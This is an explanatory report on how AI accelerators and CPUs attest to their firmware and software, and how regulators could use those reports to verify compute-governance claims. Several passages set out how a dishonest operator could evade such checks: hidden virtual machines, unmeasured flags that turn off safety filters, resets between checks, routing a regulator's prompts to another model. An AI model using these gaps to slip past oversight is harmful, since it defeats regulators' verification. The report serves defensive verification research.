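# How AI chips can report the code they run, and how those reports could be made trustworthy

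## What it means for a chip to report on the code it runs

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic for training AI models and for running trained ones, which is called inference. Data-centre GPUs are the most common kind, and Google's TPUs are another. Some accelerators can produce an attestation, a signed statement that identifies the chip and the low-level software it started with. The main commercial use of attestations is in the cloud, where customers want to check machines that someone else operates. AI governance researchers hope to use them for the harder task of checking whether a company or state that owns its chips is following rules on AI.

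Suppose a company with 10,000 GPUs in one data centre declares that for three months they ran only inference, and only on a model that had passed a set of safety tests. A regulator wants to check this. Inspecting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, would help, but the company will not hand them over because anyone with a copy can run the model. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) works through a similar example.

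Sending test prompts to the company's public service is not enough either. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains why. The regulator learns nothing from test prompts about models that the company runs privately. A dishonest company might also recognise the regulator's prompts or network address and route those prompts to a better-behaved model. And a model's answers don't establish how it was trained. So the regulator needs evidence from inside the machines that can be obtained without moving the weights.

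Baker and colleagues use two terms from computer security. The prover is the party that has to show its compliance, and the verifier is the party that checks it. Here the company is the prover and the regulator is the verifier. Under an international agreement, the prover could be a government, which would be responsible for the companies on its territory.

The idea of using the chips themselves for this is several years old. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) recommended that industry and academia develop hardware security features for AI accelerators, or at least agree on good practice for using secure hardware in machine learning.

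### One prompt, many layers of code

The code a chip runs is more like a dozen programs than one. When a user sends the company's model a question, the text arrives at a server. The server's main processor (the host CPU) runs an inference engine, software such as vLLM that combines the model's weights with the user's input to generate an answer.

Before that engine could start, the server had to boot, and Gloria Z lists the stages. Code in the CPU's read-only memory runs first and loads the firmware, the low-level software that starts up the memory and the attached devices. The firmware loads a bootloader, which loads the core of the operating system and hands control to it. A cloud machine usually also has a hypervisor, which divides one physical computer into several virtual ones, each with its own operating system. The inference engine comes last and has the fewest privileges. Ordinarily,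 the hypervisor can read everything in the memory of the virtual machines it manages, so whether the engine runs correctly depends on all the software beneath it.

The engine sends the heavy arithmetic to the accelerator through a driver, the part of the system software that controls the device. The weights and the prompt go into the accelerator's own memory, along with kernels, which are small programs that each do one job, such as multiplying two matrices. (These are unrelated to the kernel at the core of an operating system.) A single answer takes a great many kernel launches. Beneath the kernels, the accelerator runs its own firmware, which starts the chip and controls it at a level the driver cannot reach.

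The company could cheat at almost any of these layers. It could replace the inference engine with a training program, or run the approved engine with different weights, which would leave all the code as declared. A modified driver could run extra kernels between the legitimate ones. The accelerator's firmware might be unmodified in all these cases, so a report that covers only the firmware would look the same whether the chip was answering questions or training a new model.

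### Hashes, signatures, certificates and nonces

Attestation rests on a few standard cryptographic tools.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, called the file's hash. Under SHA-256, a common hash function, the word "hello" gives a 64-digit hexadecimal number that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. NIST, the US standards agency, calls a hash algorithm secure if nobody can feasibly find a message that fits a given hash, or two messages with the same hash. If the safety testers recorded the hash of the weights they tested, the company can later show the regulator that a file contains the same weights by letting a trusted program hash it, without the weights leaving the building.

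A digital signature shows who issued a message and that nobody has changed it since. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. If a chip signs "firmware hash 2cf24dba…" and the company changes the hash to "185f8db3…", the check fails.

The signature alone proves only that the holder of some private key signed the message. A certificate, which is a statement signed by a party the verifier already trusts, identifies the key's holder. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's general description of attestation, gives an example in which a manufacturer certifies a public key whose private half exists only inside one device. Certificates can also form a chain, in which the chip producer's root key signs a certificate for the chip's identity key,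 and the identity key signs a certificate for the key that signs reports. The verifier therefore has to trust the chip producer, because anyone who controls the producer's root key could certify a key that isn't in any chip.

A nonce is an unpredictable number that the verifier uses once, to stop the prover from replaying an old report. Without a nonce, the company could save a clean report on Monday, misuse the chips on Friday, and send Monday's report again. So on Friday the regulator sends a fresh number, say 83914, and accepts only a report whose signature covers that number. Birkholz and colleagues caution that the nonce proves the chip signed the report after Friday's request, but the values in the report may be much older. For example, a chip can put a fresh signature today on a hash it took when it started three months ago.

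### Blocking code and recording it

In this field, a measurement is a hash of a piece of code or a configuration file. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022) describes how a computer collects measurements as it starts. Each stage hashes the next one before handing over control, so the firmware measures the bootloader and the bootloader measures the operating system. Nothing measures the first stage, so the verifier has to trust it outright. Engineers therefore call it the root of trust and try to keep it small. It is often code in read-only memory, which prevents attackers from rewriting it but also prevents the producer from fixing any flaws.

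The machine must also keep the measurements safe from the software it goes on to load. Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation* describes the usual method, hash-chaining. A protected register holds a value $R$, and for each new measurement $m$ the hardware computes

$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining the two values end to end. Malicious code that loads third in the sequence has left its trace in $R$ before its first instruction runs. It can add further measurements afterwards, but to restore the value of a clean start it would have to find an input that hashes to that value, and a secure hash function makes this infeasible. Engineers call a start-up of this kind measured boot.

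Secure boot uses the same sequence of stages, but its purpose is to keep unapproved code from running. Before running each stage, the machine checks its signature and stops if the signature isn't approved. On PCs, as Microsoft explains, the firmware keeps one list of trusted signers and code hashes and another of revoked code. The revoked list overrides the trusted one.

The textbook chapter *Secure Boot and Authenticated Boot Processes*, from *Trusted Computing Platforms*, explains that secure boot cancels the start-up if anything deviates from the expected state, whereas measured boot (which the chapter calls "authenticated boot") lets the machine end up in any state but records that state. If the company loads home-made firmware onto a chip, secure boot blocks it, while measured boot runs it and stores a hash that matches nothing on the regulator's list. If the company loads an old, properly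 signed version of the producer's firmware with a security flaw that hackers have since found, secure boot runs it unless somebody has revoked it. Measured boot records exactly which version is running, so the regulator can reject it.

The regulator would like both secure boot and a record, because secure boot alone gives a distant party nothing to inspect, and a record alone doesn't stop unapproved code from running. Baker and colleagues would build on secure boot because firmware and an operating system that the verifier has accepted can log everything that happens in the software running on top of them and sign the log. Secure boot covers only this system software, not the inference engine, the kernels or the weights. The hardware vendor normally decides what counts as approved, though Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to give the verifier that authority.

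With these parts in place, attestation goes as follows.

1. The verifier sends the chip a nonce.
2. The chip puts the nonce together with its stored measurements and signs the whole with its private key.
3. The prover's server passes on the signed report and the chain of certificates.
4. The verifier follows the certificates up to the producer's root key, checks the signature and the nonce, and compares each measurement with its reference value, the hash that the approved code should give.

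NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU, already supports this for its firmware.

A match in the last step means that the chip loaded the approved code. Somebody still has to read and test that code to find out whether it does what the verifier wants. Gloria Z gives the example of an online service whose attestation correctly shows that its program is running unaltered, even though that program may keep all of the user's personal data. She also points out that a measurement describes software as it was at launch, so it doesn't change if an attacker later breaks into the operating system and alters a program there.

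### Four questions about a cluster

The regulator in the example needs answers to four questions about the 10,000 GPUs:

- Which code ran?
- On which model and data did it run?
- How much computation did it use?
- Was anything left out?

The company's claim, "only inference, only on a tested model", involves all four questions. "Inference" refers to the code and "a tested model" to the weights. The weights are data that the code reads in, so a perfect answer about the code can still leave the weights unknown.

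The amount of computation matters because a company can overstate it in its declarations. If the company says that a job kept every GPU busy for a week when half of them would have been enough, the other half were free for something else.

The word "only" makes the fourth question, which is the hardest, unavoidable. The regulator wants no large job to be missing from the records, a property usually called completeness. Gloria Z describes how accurate reports can fail to provide it. The regulator checks the attestation of a virtual machine and finds the approved engine with all its safeguards. Meanwhile, the hypervisor has started a second virtual machine on the same computer, with another model and no monitoring. The first machine's report is accurate, but it doesn't cover the second machine because the two are isolated from each other by design.

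By her rough arithmetic, a check that accounts for 99 per cent of the cluster's computation would still let the company hide $10^{24}$ operations in a little under four months. If each GPU does $10^{15}$ operations a second, the remaining 1 per cent of the cluster, 100 GPUs, does $10^{17}$ a second and reaches that total in $10^{7}$ seconds. The same total is the "strict threshold" in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that advocates limits on AI development.

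Baker and colleagues organise the same problem around declarations, the confidential accounts that a prover gives of its large clusters and their use. They confine themselves to large-scale use, by which they mean thousands of high-end chips running for several months. The verifier has to show that the declared uses comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared ones. Each half can fail in two ways, which gives four tasks:

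| | What the verifier checks | How the example company could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Declared uses | The declaration is accurate | It ran a different model from the one it named |
| Declared uses | The declared activity follows the rules | It named the model truthfully, but the model never had the required tests |
| Undeclared uses | Known clusters did no other large jobs | It trained a new model on some of the 10,000 GPUs |
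| Undeclared uses | No large clusters are hidden | It has a second data centre that nobody knows of |

If all four checks succeed, the prover must be complying, because every large use of chips is either declared or undeclared. But a prover that wants to cheat will target the verifier's weakest check, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance that this check succeeds. If a regulator would spot a false declaration nine times in ten but a hidden job on a known cluster only one time in ten, it would catch such a prover about one time in ten. A prover could also commit small violations under each check that add up to a large one, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check below the overall limit, for instance at half.

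Baker and colleagues think that reports from the chips themselves could be used for the first three tasks, through workload certificates, which are signed records of the code, model and data behind a result. These certificates are still largely a proposal, and they work for the third task only if the prover can neither delete a certificate nor avoid making one. If the verifier does not trust the chips enough for that, it could monitor the known clusters from outside with devices such as network taps, which record the traffic on their cables. Neither method works on a hidden data centre, because the verifier cannot send a nonce to chips or tap cables it does not know about. To find hidden data centres, Baker and colleagues turn mainly to physical evidence, such as tracking samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, and to whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

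## How current accelerators prove their identity and firmware

NVIDIA built attestation into the H100 for cloud customers. Before a hospital sends patient records to a model on a rented H100, for example, it wants to know that the chip is genuine and that the cloud company cannot read the chip's memory. The H100 therefore has a confidential computing mode, in which hardware isolation and encryption hide a customer's work from the machine's operator. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) calls it the first commercial confidential computing system for GPUs. The mode also requires a CPU that supports confidential virtual machines, whose memory the CPU encrypts so that the hypervisor cannot read it. The customer works inside one of these virtual machines, and the GPU's driver runs there too.

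In this arrangement, the customer is verifying a cloud operator it doesn't trust. The regulator in the example is worse off because the company under inspection both owns the GPUs and controls the virtual machine that contains the driver. NVIDIA's standard procedure runs the verifier's software inside that virtual machine, so a regulator would have to choose the nonce itself and check the results on its own computers.

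### A key in the fuses and a chain of certificates

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a private key into each H100's fuses, which are circuit elements that can be set only once. According to NVIDIA's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), the company keeps the matching public key and destroys every other copy of the private key. Outsiders have to trust that NVIDIA does destroy them.

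This identity key certifies the attestation key, which signs the reports. At every full reset, the GPU regenerates the attestation key from measurements it takes as it starts, including the state of certain security fuses. The calculation is deterministic, so the same starting state always gives the same key.

Gu and colleagues describe a chain of five certificates. From the top down, they are:

1. the root certificate, which NVIDIA signs itself
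2. the model certificate (for the model of chip, not an AI model)
3. the provisioner certificate
4. the device identity certificate, for the key in the fuses
5. the attestation certificate, for the key that signs reports

The GPU supplies the last two certificates in the chain, and the driver supplies the other three. A dishonest driver could supply a false root certificate, so the verifier discards the driver's copy and uses its own.

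### Start-up and the SPDM session

The GPU contains several small processors that start one another. On some boards, an external security chip, Microchip's CEC1736, first checks the Foundation Security Processor's firmware, and that processor's own read-only code checks it too. The driver then supplies the firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU's resources. The Foundation Security Processor verifies NVIDIA's signature on this firmware before running it. The Secure Processor starts last. It decrypts incoming data and checks that nobody has tampered with commands in transit.

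Part of the GPU's firmware, the VBIOS, is stored in flash memory on the board. The driver loads the rest from files on the server each time the GPU starts.

Next, the driver and the GPU open a session under SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard that lets one component authenticate another, ask for its measurements and set up encryption. They need encryption because an attacker with the right equipment can record or alter traffic on PCIe, the connection between CPU and GPU. A Diffie–Hellman exchange gives both ends the same secret number without either of them sending it. They derive the working keys from this secret. Gu and colleagues list 44 of these keys on the H100: six for the GPU System Processor, six for the Secure Processor and 32 for the engines that copy data in and out.

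The CPU and the GPU cannot read each other's protected memory, so the sender encrypts its data and puts it in a shared buffer, and the receiver decrypts it. Both ends also count messages, so a recorded message fails if someone sends it again. If the driver shuts down, the keys are lost, and the GPU refuses a new session until a reset has wiped its memory. The operator must also reset the GPU to switch confidential mode on or off. A regulator who collects a report every Monday learns the GPU's mode only on Mondays, because the operator could reset the GPU on Tuesday and run it in ordinary mode for the rest of the week.

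### From nonce to verdict

The verifier sends a nonce of at least 128 bits, and the driver passes it to the GPU. The GPU returns a signed report that contains 64 records, each with a hash of one measured component. The report also identifies the driver and VBIOS versions.

A verifier can check the report locally or, in what Nertney presents as the primary method, send it to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service. The service first checks the five certificates and queries another NVIDIA service, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), to find out whether the company has revoked any of them. It then checks the report's signature and nonce. It stores each nonce for 24 hours and rejects a repeat for the same GPU, but only if the repeat reaches the same server instance.

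The service next compares the hashes in the report with reference values, which NVIDIA publishes in files named Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs), one for each driver release and one for each VBIOS release. Before comparing, the service picks the two files that match the versions in the report and checks NVIDIA's signature on them. Anyone can request the list of files from NVIDIA's server. One entry shown in IETF's *nvidia endorsement distribution api*, for example, is for driver 535.104.05 on the Hopper chip. A regulator can use the files to confirm that a hash belongs to an NVIDIA release, but not to judge what the firmware does, because they contain no source code.

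Finally, the service returns a signed token with the outcome of each check. Nertney notes that a policy can accept a GPU with some mismatched measurements if the verifier knows the reason for the mismatch. A regulator should therefore read the individual results and know which policy produced the verdict.

### What the 64 records cover

The name "driver measurements" is misleading. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reports that attestation still passed after they altered and loaded the driver's kernel module, the part that runs inside the operating system. A reply explains that the GPU measures the firmware files that the driver loads onto it, not the driver itself, which runs on the CPU.

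This gap matters a lot to the regulator because the driver holds the session keys and controls access to the GPU. The developer concluded that the CPU's attestation would have to cover the driver. Combined CPU and GPU reports can do this.

| Item | Does the GPU's report cover it? |
|---|---|
| VBIOS, from flash memory | Yes |
| GPU firmware that the driver loads | Yes |
| Security fuses and current security settings | Yes |
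| The driver itself | No, only its version number |
| The inference engine or training program | No |
| Kernels | No |
| Model weights, prompts and training data | No |
| Number of operations | No |

Kernels travel to the GPU encrypted, which lets the GPU verify that they came from the virtual machine at the other end of the session. But the GPU runs whatever that machine sends and does not include a hash of it in its attestation report.

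The H100 has hardware performance counters, which developers use to find slow spots in their programs. NVIDIA disables them in full confidential mode because an attacker could use them to infer what a customer is doing. A verifier therefore can't use them to estimate a job's size in the mode that gives it an attested GPU. NVIDIA's separate developer mode keeps both the counters and the encryption on.

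Even the covered items are hard to interpret individually. NVIDIA's reference files give the GPU's records generic names such as "Measurement_1", so a verifier can tell that a record differs from its reference value but not which component it belongs to.

### What outsiders could establish

Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University tried to reconstruct the system from patents, talks, forum posts and experiments. The driver's kernel module is the only component with public source code. The researchers added logging to it, intercepted the encryption functions that NVIDIA's CUDA software calls, and ran the modified software in confidential virtual machines with one H100 each.

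From there the researchers could follow the traffic between the driver and the GPU and work out the purpose of most keys, but they could not see into the GPU. According to NVIDIA's patents, the Secure Processor signs the reports, but an NVIDIA presentation assigns this job to the Foundation Security Processor, and the researchers could not settle which is right. They also could not find out how the GPU System Processor verifies the Secure Processor's firmware, or how NVIDIA installs and updates that firmware. They describe their account of how the GPU receives and launches kernels in this mode as informed speculation, because that part of CUDA is closed.

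In their view, users don't need to know which of the two processors does the signing, since they have to trust both anyway. That is right for a hospital that has already decided to trust NVIDIA, but a government that wanted to audit the root of trust would first have to learn which processor to audit.

Gu and colleagues tested the barrier between the GPU and its host by reading the whole 16-megabyte address range through which a host normally reaches the GPU's control registers. This took about 4.2 million four-byte reads. In ordinary mode, 7.94 per cent of the reads returned a non-zero value. In confidential mode, 99.78 per cent returned zero, and only 1,042 locations still gave values. The barrier therefore blocks nearly everything, but NVIDIA has not published what the remaining registers do, and the researchers asked it to do so. They also told the company about several leaks of timing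 and other metadata.

### From Hopper to Blackwell

NVIDIA built up the H100's security features over several generations. According to Nertney, the V100 authenticated its firmware at start-up, the T4 added encryption of the firmware, and the Ampere generation added an external chip that checks whether NVIDIA has revoked the firmware. The H100's generation, Hopper, added confidential computing.

Hopper's support for confidential computing across several GPUs was limited. When Gu and colleagues wrote in July 2025, NVIDIA's software could give a confidential virtual machine only one H100, far too little for training a large model. The sources also disagree about whether traffic over NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs, is encrypted. Nertney's 2023 early-access paper describes encrypted transfers, but Gu and colleagues, citing a 2025 presentation by Nertney, report that NVLink traffic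 on Hopper would stay unencrypted even with several GPUs enabled. The later account is probably more accurate, since Nertney warned in the 2023 paper that early releases might not support all its claims.

Gu and colleagues expected Blackwell, the next generation, to add NVLink encryption and trusted I/O. With trusted I/O, the CPU lets an attested GPU access the virtual machine's private memory, so the two no longer need to encrypt everything in software and pass it through a shared buffer.

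Both generations now support attestation of several GPUs at once. Intel's Trust Authority, a service that checks attestations for customers, supports the H100 and Blackwell's B200 and accepts up to eight GPUs per request (Intel, 2026), so the regulator's 10,000 GPUs would take 1,250 requests. NVIDIA's documentation is slightly out of date. Its *GPU Claims*, which lists the fields in the service's results, still defines the architecture check as "Ampere or Hopper", although a Blackwell chip passes that check in Intel's sample result.

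The newer result format also gives less detail about failed matches. In version 1.0, the remote service listed the records that failed to match, with their measured and expected values. NVIDIA's field list for version 3.0 has no such entry.

### Network cards and switches

In a large cluster, data also pass through network cards and switches, which run their own firmware. NVIDIA offers SPDM attestation for its ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 network cards, the BlueField-3, and the NVLink6 switch chip. As with the GPUs, NVIDIA both vouches for the devices and supplies the reference values.

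The cards use a similar chain of keys. According to NVIDIA's *ConnectX7 Certificates*, the first three certificates come with the card's firmware image, and the factory writes the fourth into write-protected memory. The card generates the rest each time it starts and signs the measurements with the last certificate's key. Customers can also install their own certificate chains. In principle, a regulator could use one to give a card an identity that does not depend on NVIDIA's root key, although the card would still rely on NVIDIA's hardware and firmware.

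NVIDIA documents the ConnectX-8's measurements much more openly than the GPU's. *ConnectX-8 Measurements* lists what each numbered record contains. Record 11 is a hash of the network firmware, records 3 to 6 are hashes of its configuration, and record 12 is a hash of the hardware configuration. Record 14 shows whether anyone has applied a debug token since the last reset. If record 14 changes, a verifier can ask about debugging, whereas with a GPU it could see only that one of 64 numbers had changed.

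Switches are more complicated because several components in the same tray attest separately. In the switch tray that NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements* covers, external security chips guard the management controller, a programmable logic chip, the CPU's start-up firmware and the NVLink switches. Each security chip measures itself and the component it guards. Some mismatches between these measurements and the reference files will have innocent causes. If an operator updates the management controller but not the logic chip, for example, the pair's measurements may no longer match any reference file that NVIDIA has published.

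A switch's report can also help the regulator work out how a cluster is wired. Under NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims*, a switch's result may include identifiers for its links to GPUs, and a GPU's result may include the matching identifiers for its switches. A verifier could compare the two lists to find a GPU that is attached to a switch but missing from the company's submission. However, both fields are optional and cover only GPUs that share a switch.

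None of these devices measures the data passing through it, so a network card with attested firmware will still carry the traffic of a forbidden training run.

### Chips from other producers

NVIDIA's scheme does not cover AMD's GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium or Huawei's Ascend chips, because NVIDIA owns the root key, reference files and revocation service. For each additional manufacturer whose chips are in a cluster, a regulator would need to find out whether each chip has its own secret key, who certifies that key, what the chip hashes, and who publishes the reference values.

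CPU makers' approaches have more in common. AMD's SEV-TIO and Intel's TDX Connect both let a confidential virtual machine work directly with an attested device. Gu and colleagues explain that both use SPDM to identify the device and two further standards to manage its connection and encrypt its PCIe traffic. In principle, an accelerator from any producer could connect this way if it supported the same standards. But SPDM specifies how devices exchange measurements and leaves the choice of what to measure largely to the producer. Even NVIDIA's own products differ in what they measure. The reference file for the ConnectX-7 has hashes of four successive levels of boot firmware, according to NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Manifest*, while the ConnectX-8 file has separate records for configuration and debugging.

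Researchers have built or proposed confidential computing for other accelerators, and Gu and colleagues observe that designers of these accelerators usually have more freedom to change the hardware. NVIDIA's closed designs have limited what outside researchers can do. Graviton, an earlier research proposal, called for modifying the part of the GPU that processes commands, but its designers could test the idea only by emulation.

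### One report, field by field

Intel's documentation includes a sample result for two Blackwell GPUs. The table covers the fields for the first GPU and the overall result, without the prefixes that most field names share. The values come from NVIDIA's service, which Intel's service calls.

| Field | Value | What a verifier may conclude | Whom it must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| `iss` | NVIDIA's verification service | NVIDIA's service made these checks, if the token's signature is valid | NVIDIA's service, and Intel if its token carries the result |
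| `eat_nonce`, `nonce-match` | A 64-digit hexadecimal number; true | The GPU signed after the verifier chose the nonce | The GPU's signing hardware |
| `report-parsed`, `signature-verified` | True | The holder of the attestation key signed the report, and nobody has changed it | NVIDIA, to have kept no copy of the identity key |
| `report-cert-chain` | Valid; OCSP status good; expires in the year 9999 | NVIDIA certified this chip and has not revoked the certificate | NVIDIA, as certifier and keeper of the revocation records |
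| `fwid-match` | True | The firmware identifier in the certificate agrees with the report | The GPU's first-stage code |
| `attestation-warning` | Empty | NVIDIA has not put the certificate on hold | NVIDIA |
| `ueid` | A 48-digit number | Which individual chip answered | NVIDIA, to give no two chips the same identity |
| `attester_type`, `hwmodel`, `arch-check` | NVGPU; GB100; true | The device is a Blackwell GPU of a supported type | NVIDIA |
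| `oemid` | 5703 | Which company made the firmware | NVIDIA |
| `secboot` | True | The GPU would start only firmware with NVIDIA's signature | The GPU's hardware, and NVIDIA to guard its signing key |
| `dbgstat` | Disabled | The debugging facilities were off | The GPU's hardware and firmware |
| `driver-version`, `vbios-version` | 590.48.01; 97.00.D9.00.35 | Which reference files apply | The GPU's firmware |
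| Ten `driver-rim` and `vbios-rim` fields on fetching, format, signature, version and readability | All true | The service found the right reference files, with NVIDIA's signature | NVIDIA, as supplier of the reference values |
| `driver-rim-cert-chain`, `vbios-rim-cert-chain` | Valid; expire in December and October 2027 | NVIDIA still stands behind both files | NVIDIA |
| `vbios-index-no-conflict` | True | The two files do not set values for the same record | NVIDIA's service |
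| `measres` | Success | The measured firmware and settings match NVIDIA's reference values | NVIDIA, for the firmware's behaviour |
| `submods` | One SHA-256 hash per GPU | The details for each GPU belong to this overall result | NVIDIA's service |
| `overall-att-result` | True | Both GPUs passed | Everyone above |

The verifier can conclude that two particular Blackwell GPUs were running NVIDIA-approved firmware, with debugging off, when they responded. It can collect the `ueid` numbers from all 1,250 requests and count 10,000 different chips. It cannot tell whether the company has other chips, or whether these are in the declared building.

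A chip's certificate doesn't expire until the year 9999, so if an attacker extracts the key from one GPU, verifiers will keep accepting that key until NVIDIA revokes the certificate.

Intel also publishes a result in which the second GPU fails. Its signature, nonce and secure boot checks all pass, but `measres` shows a failed comparison and neither reference file matches the GPU's version. From this result, the regulator would know that the chip is genuine and accepts only firmware signed by NVIDIA, but not that its firmware is a release the regulator has approved. Intel suggests that an operator might quarantine such a GPU or take it offline.

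NVIDIA appears in nearly every row of the last column, and a verifier can remove it from only a few. Intel offers a local verifier that makes the comparisons itself instead of calling NVIDIA's attestation service, but it still fetches the reference values and revocation status from NVIDIA. A fully disconnected verifier could store copies of both, but Nertney warns that the stored revocation status may be out of date.

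## Extending the report from firmware to the AI software

The GPU's report covers its firmware but not the AI software, so evidence about that software has to come from the CPU. When a host starts a confidential virtual machine, the CPU hashes the initial contents of the machine's memory, and it can later include that hash in a signed attestation. Intel calls combining this attestation with the GPU's report "composite attestation", and recommends it over a GPU report alone because the GPU depends on the virtual machine for its data and commands.

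Intel's service puts the two together in four steps:

1. A client program in the virtual machine collects the CPU's signed report and, through the driver, a report from each GPU.
2. The client sends all of them to Intel.
3. Intel checks the CPU's report and forwards the GPUs' reports to NVIDIA, which returns a signed token with its results.
4. Intel copies NVIDIA's token into a larger one, signs that and returns it.

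The verifier receives one document with a section on the virtual machine and a section on the GPUs. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel does not issue the document. The procedure also assumes that both reports come from the same computer, but an attacker may be able to pass off reports from different computers as coming from one.

### From the boot image to the kernels

The CPU's launch measurement covers only what is in memory when the virtual machine starts, before the inference engine has loaded. Software inside the virtual machine has to measure what loads later. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes two ways of doing this.

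Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture can hash files as programs open them. It logs each file's path and hash and adds every entry to a hash chain in a register that the operating system cannot rewrite. The verifier recomputes the chain to make sure that nobody has edited the log, then checks the entries and might, for example, reject a library version with a known security hole.

The other way uses containers, which package a program with its libraries. The host gives the virtual machine a policy that lists the hashes of permitted containers, and the CPU includes the policy's hash in its report. A policy engine inside the virtual machine checks the policy against that hash and starts only the containers on the list. The verifier then checks that the launch measurement matches the expected container software, that the policy's hash matches the expected policy, and that the container's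 hash in the policy matches the expected container. If a dishonest host supplies a different policy, the report will contain a different hash.

Reporting the model weights takes another step. In Imamura's design for a secret model behind an open-source server, the server hashes the weights as it loads them and puts the result in a part of the report that software can fill in. The CPU signs whatever the server puts there, so the verifier can trust the hash only because it has already checked the server's code.

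Nobody hashes the kernels, so the verifier has to infer which ones ran. It knows which engine and driver were running, and the GPU takes encrypted commands only from their virtual machine, so the kernels must be the ones that this software sends. Even a verifier that knows the software perfectly may not be able to list them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes serving software that times several versions of a kernel and picks the fastest, so the same program can send different kernels on different occasions.

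| Layer | Who hashes it |
|---|---|
| The virtual machine's initial memory | The CPU |
| Driver, container and inference engine | Software in the virtual machine, which the CPU has measured |
| GPU firmware | The GPU |
| Model weights | The inference server |
| Kernels | Nobody |

The report can also omit something at each layer. Gloria Z reports that the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasized incomplete measurements in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI service. Start-up options, environment variables and feature flags can change what a program does without changing the program itself. If an unmeasured option turns off a safety filter, the company can run the approved engine without the filter and still pass the check. Similarly, if a method of hashing weights ignores the order of the values, two very different models can have the same hash, even though nobody has broken the hash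 function.

### Connecting a hash to source code

If every measurement of closed software matches its reference value, the verifier learns only that software with a particular hash is running, as Imamura points out. That software could contain a backdoor. For everything else, the verifier has to trust whoever supplied the reference value. This is usually the developer, which may be the company under inspection when the verifier is a regulator.

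The remedy is simplest for open-source programs. The regulator reads the code, compiles it and compares hashes. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Ordinary builds often aren't reproducible because some part of the process varies between computers. Developers can specify the exact version of every compiler, library and script by its hash, but Gloria Z says full reproducibility is still not the norm. Many projects instead use a build service such as GitHub Actions, which signs a statement that it produced a given file from a given version of the source, but the regulator then has to trust the service.

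An attestable build reduces the need for that trust. Hugenroth and colleagues proposed the idea in 2025, and Imamura builds on it. The compiler runs inside attested hardware, which signs the hash of the source code together with the measurement of the finished program. The build doesn't have to be reproducible, and the source can stay secret.

The regulator still cannot read the secret source code. Imamura adds automated audits of the code, run in the same way. An attested auditing program takes in the source, runs tests or security scanners, and signs the source's hash together with the verdict. The regulator checks that both certificates contain the same source hash and that the program's measurement matches the one in the running server's report. It then knows that the running program came from source code that passed these audits. The regulator must be able to inspect the compiler and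 the auditing program, or it would have to trust their suppliers.

Imamura's prototype is much smaller than the proposal. It scans a Python script with a tool called Bandit inside an Intel enclave, a region of memory that hardware isolates from the rest of the computer. It produces the certificate but does not test the full chain to a running server. The verdicts also have limits, because a developer can run many audits and show only the favourable ones. The regulator should therefore specify the audits in advance. A clean result from random testing means only that the test found no failure while it ran.

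Another safeguard is a public log, a list that allows additions but no deletions. The developer adds the hash of every release to the log, and users' apps refuse to connect to software that isn't on it. The developer then can't secretly give one user a special version with a backdoor, because outsiders could find that version in the log. Software in the log can still be bad, since the log only ensures that everyone can look at the same releases.

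### Private AI services already in use

Several companies use these methods to provide AI services whose operators are not supposed to see users' data. In the designs from Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil that Gloria Z compares, the user's app acts as the verifier. It checks the server's attestation and then opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected environment.

Apple has published the most for outsiders to check. In 2024 it introduced Private Cloud Compute to handle requests too demanding for a phone. In an announcement quoted by Willison (2024), Apple promised to publish the software image of every production build and said its devices would send data only to servers that attest to running a listed build. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* also rules out any interface that would let Apple engineers bypass the privacy protections, even during an outage.

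MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) reports that researchers can inspect each release, check the log for consistency and run a release in a virtual machine on a Mac. But Apple released source code only for selected components. For the rest, an outsider can confirm that the published file is the one running and can test it, but must reverse-engineer it to learn how it works.

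The original service ran entirely on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres, so every signature led back to Apple. In June 2026 the company extended the service to Google Cloud, with Intel CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. According to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026), any component that could leak user data now needs at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of the Google machines in the service. It planned to phase in the full protections over the summer. A regulator could use both ideas. With two roots of trust, one dishonest chip producer could not forge the whole report, and a ledger would give an inspector a list of machines to count.

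In Tinfoil's design, a customer can learn whether the GPUs passed attestation by checking the CPU's report. The virtual machine image commits to a configuration file and includes a small boot program that runs before anything else. The boot program enforces the configuration, fetches the GPUs' attestations and adds the outcome to the report that the CPU signs.

An outsider assessing WhatsApp's service can rely on the app's own check and the Trail of Bits audit. Google's users also rely on the app's check of the server. Google mentions protected execution on accelerators in its design. If those accelerators are TPUs, Google both makes the chips and runs the service, so a regulator would have to trust Google for both.

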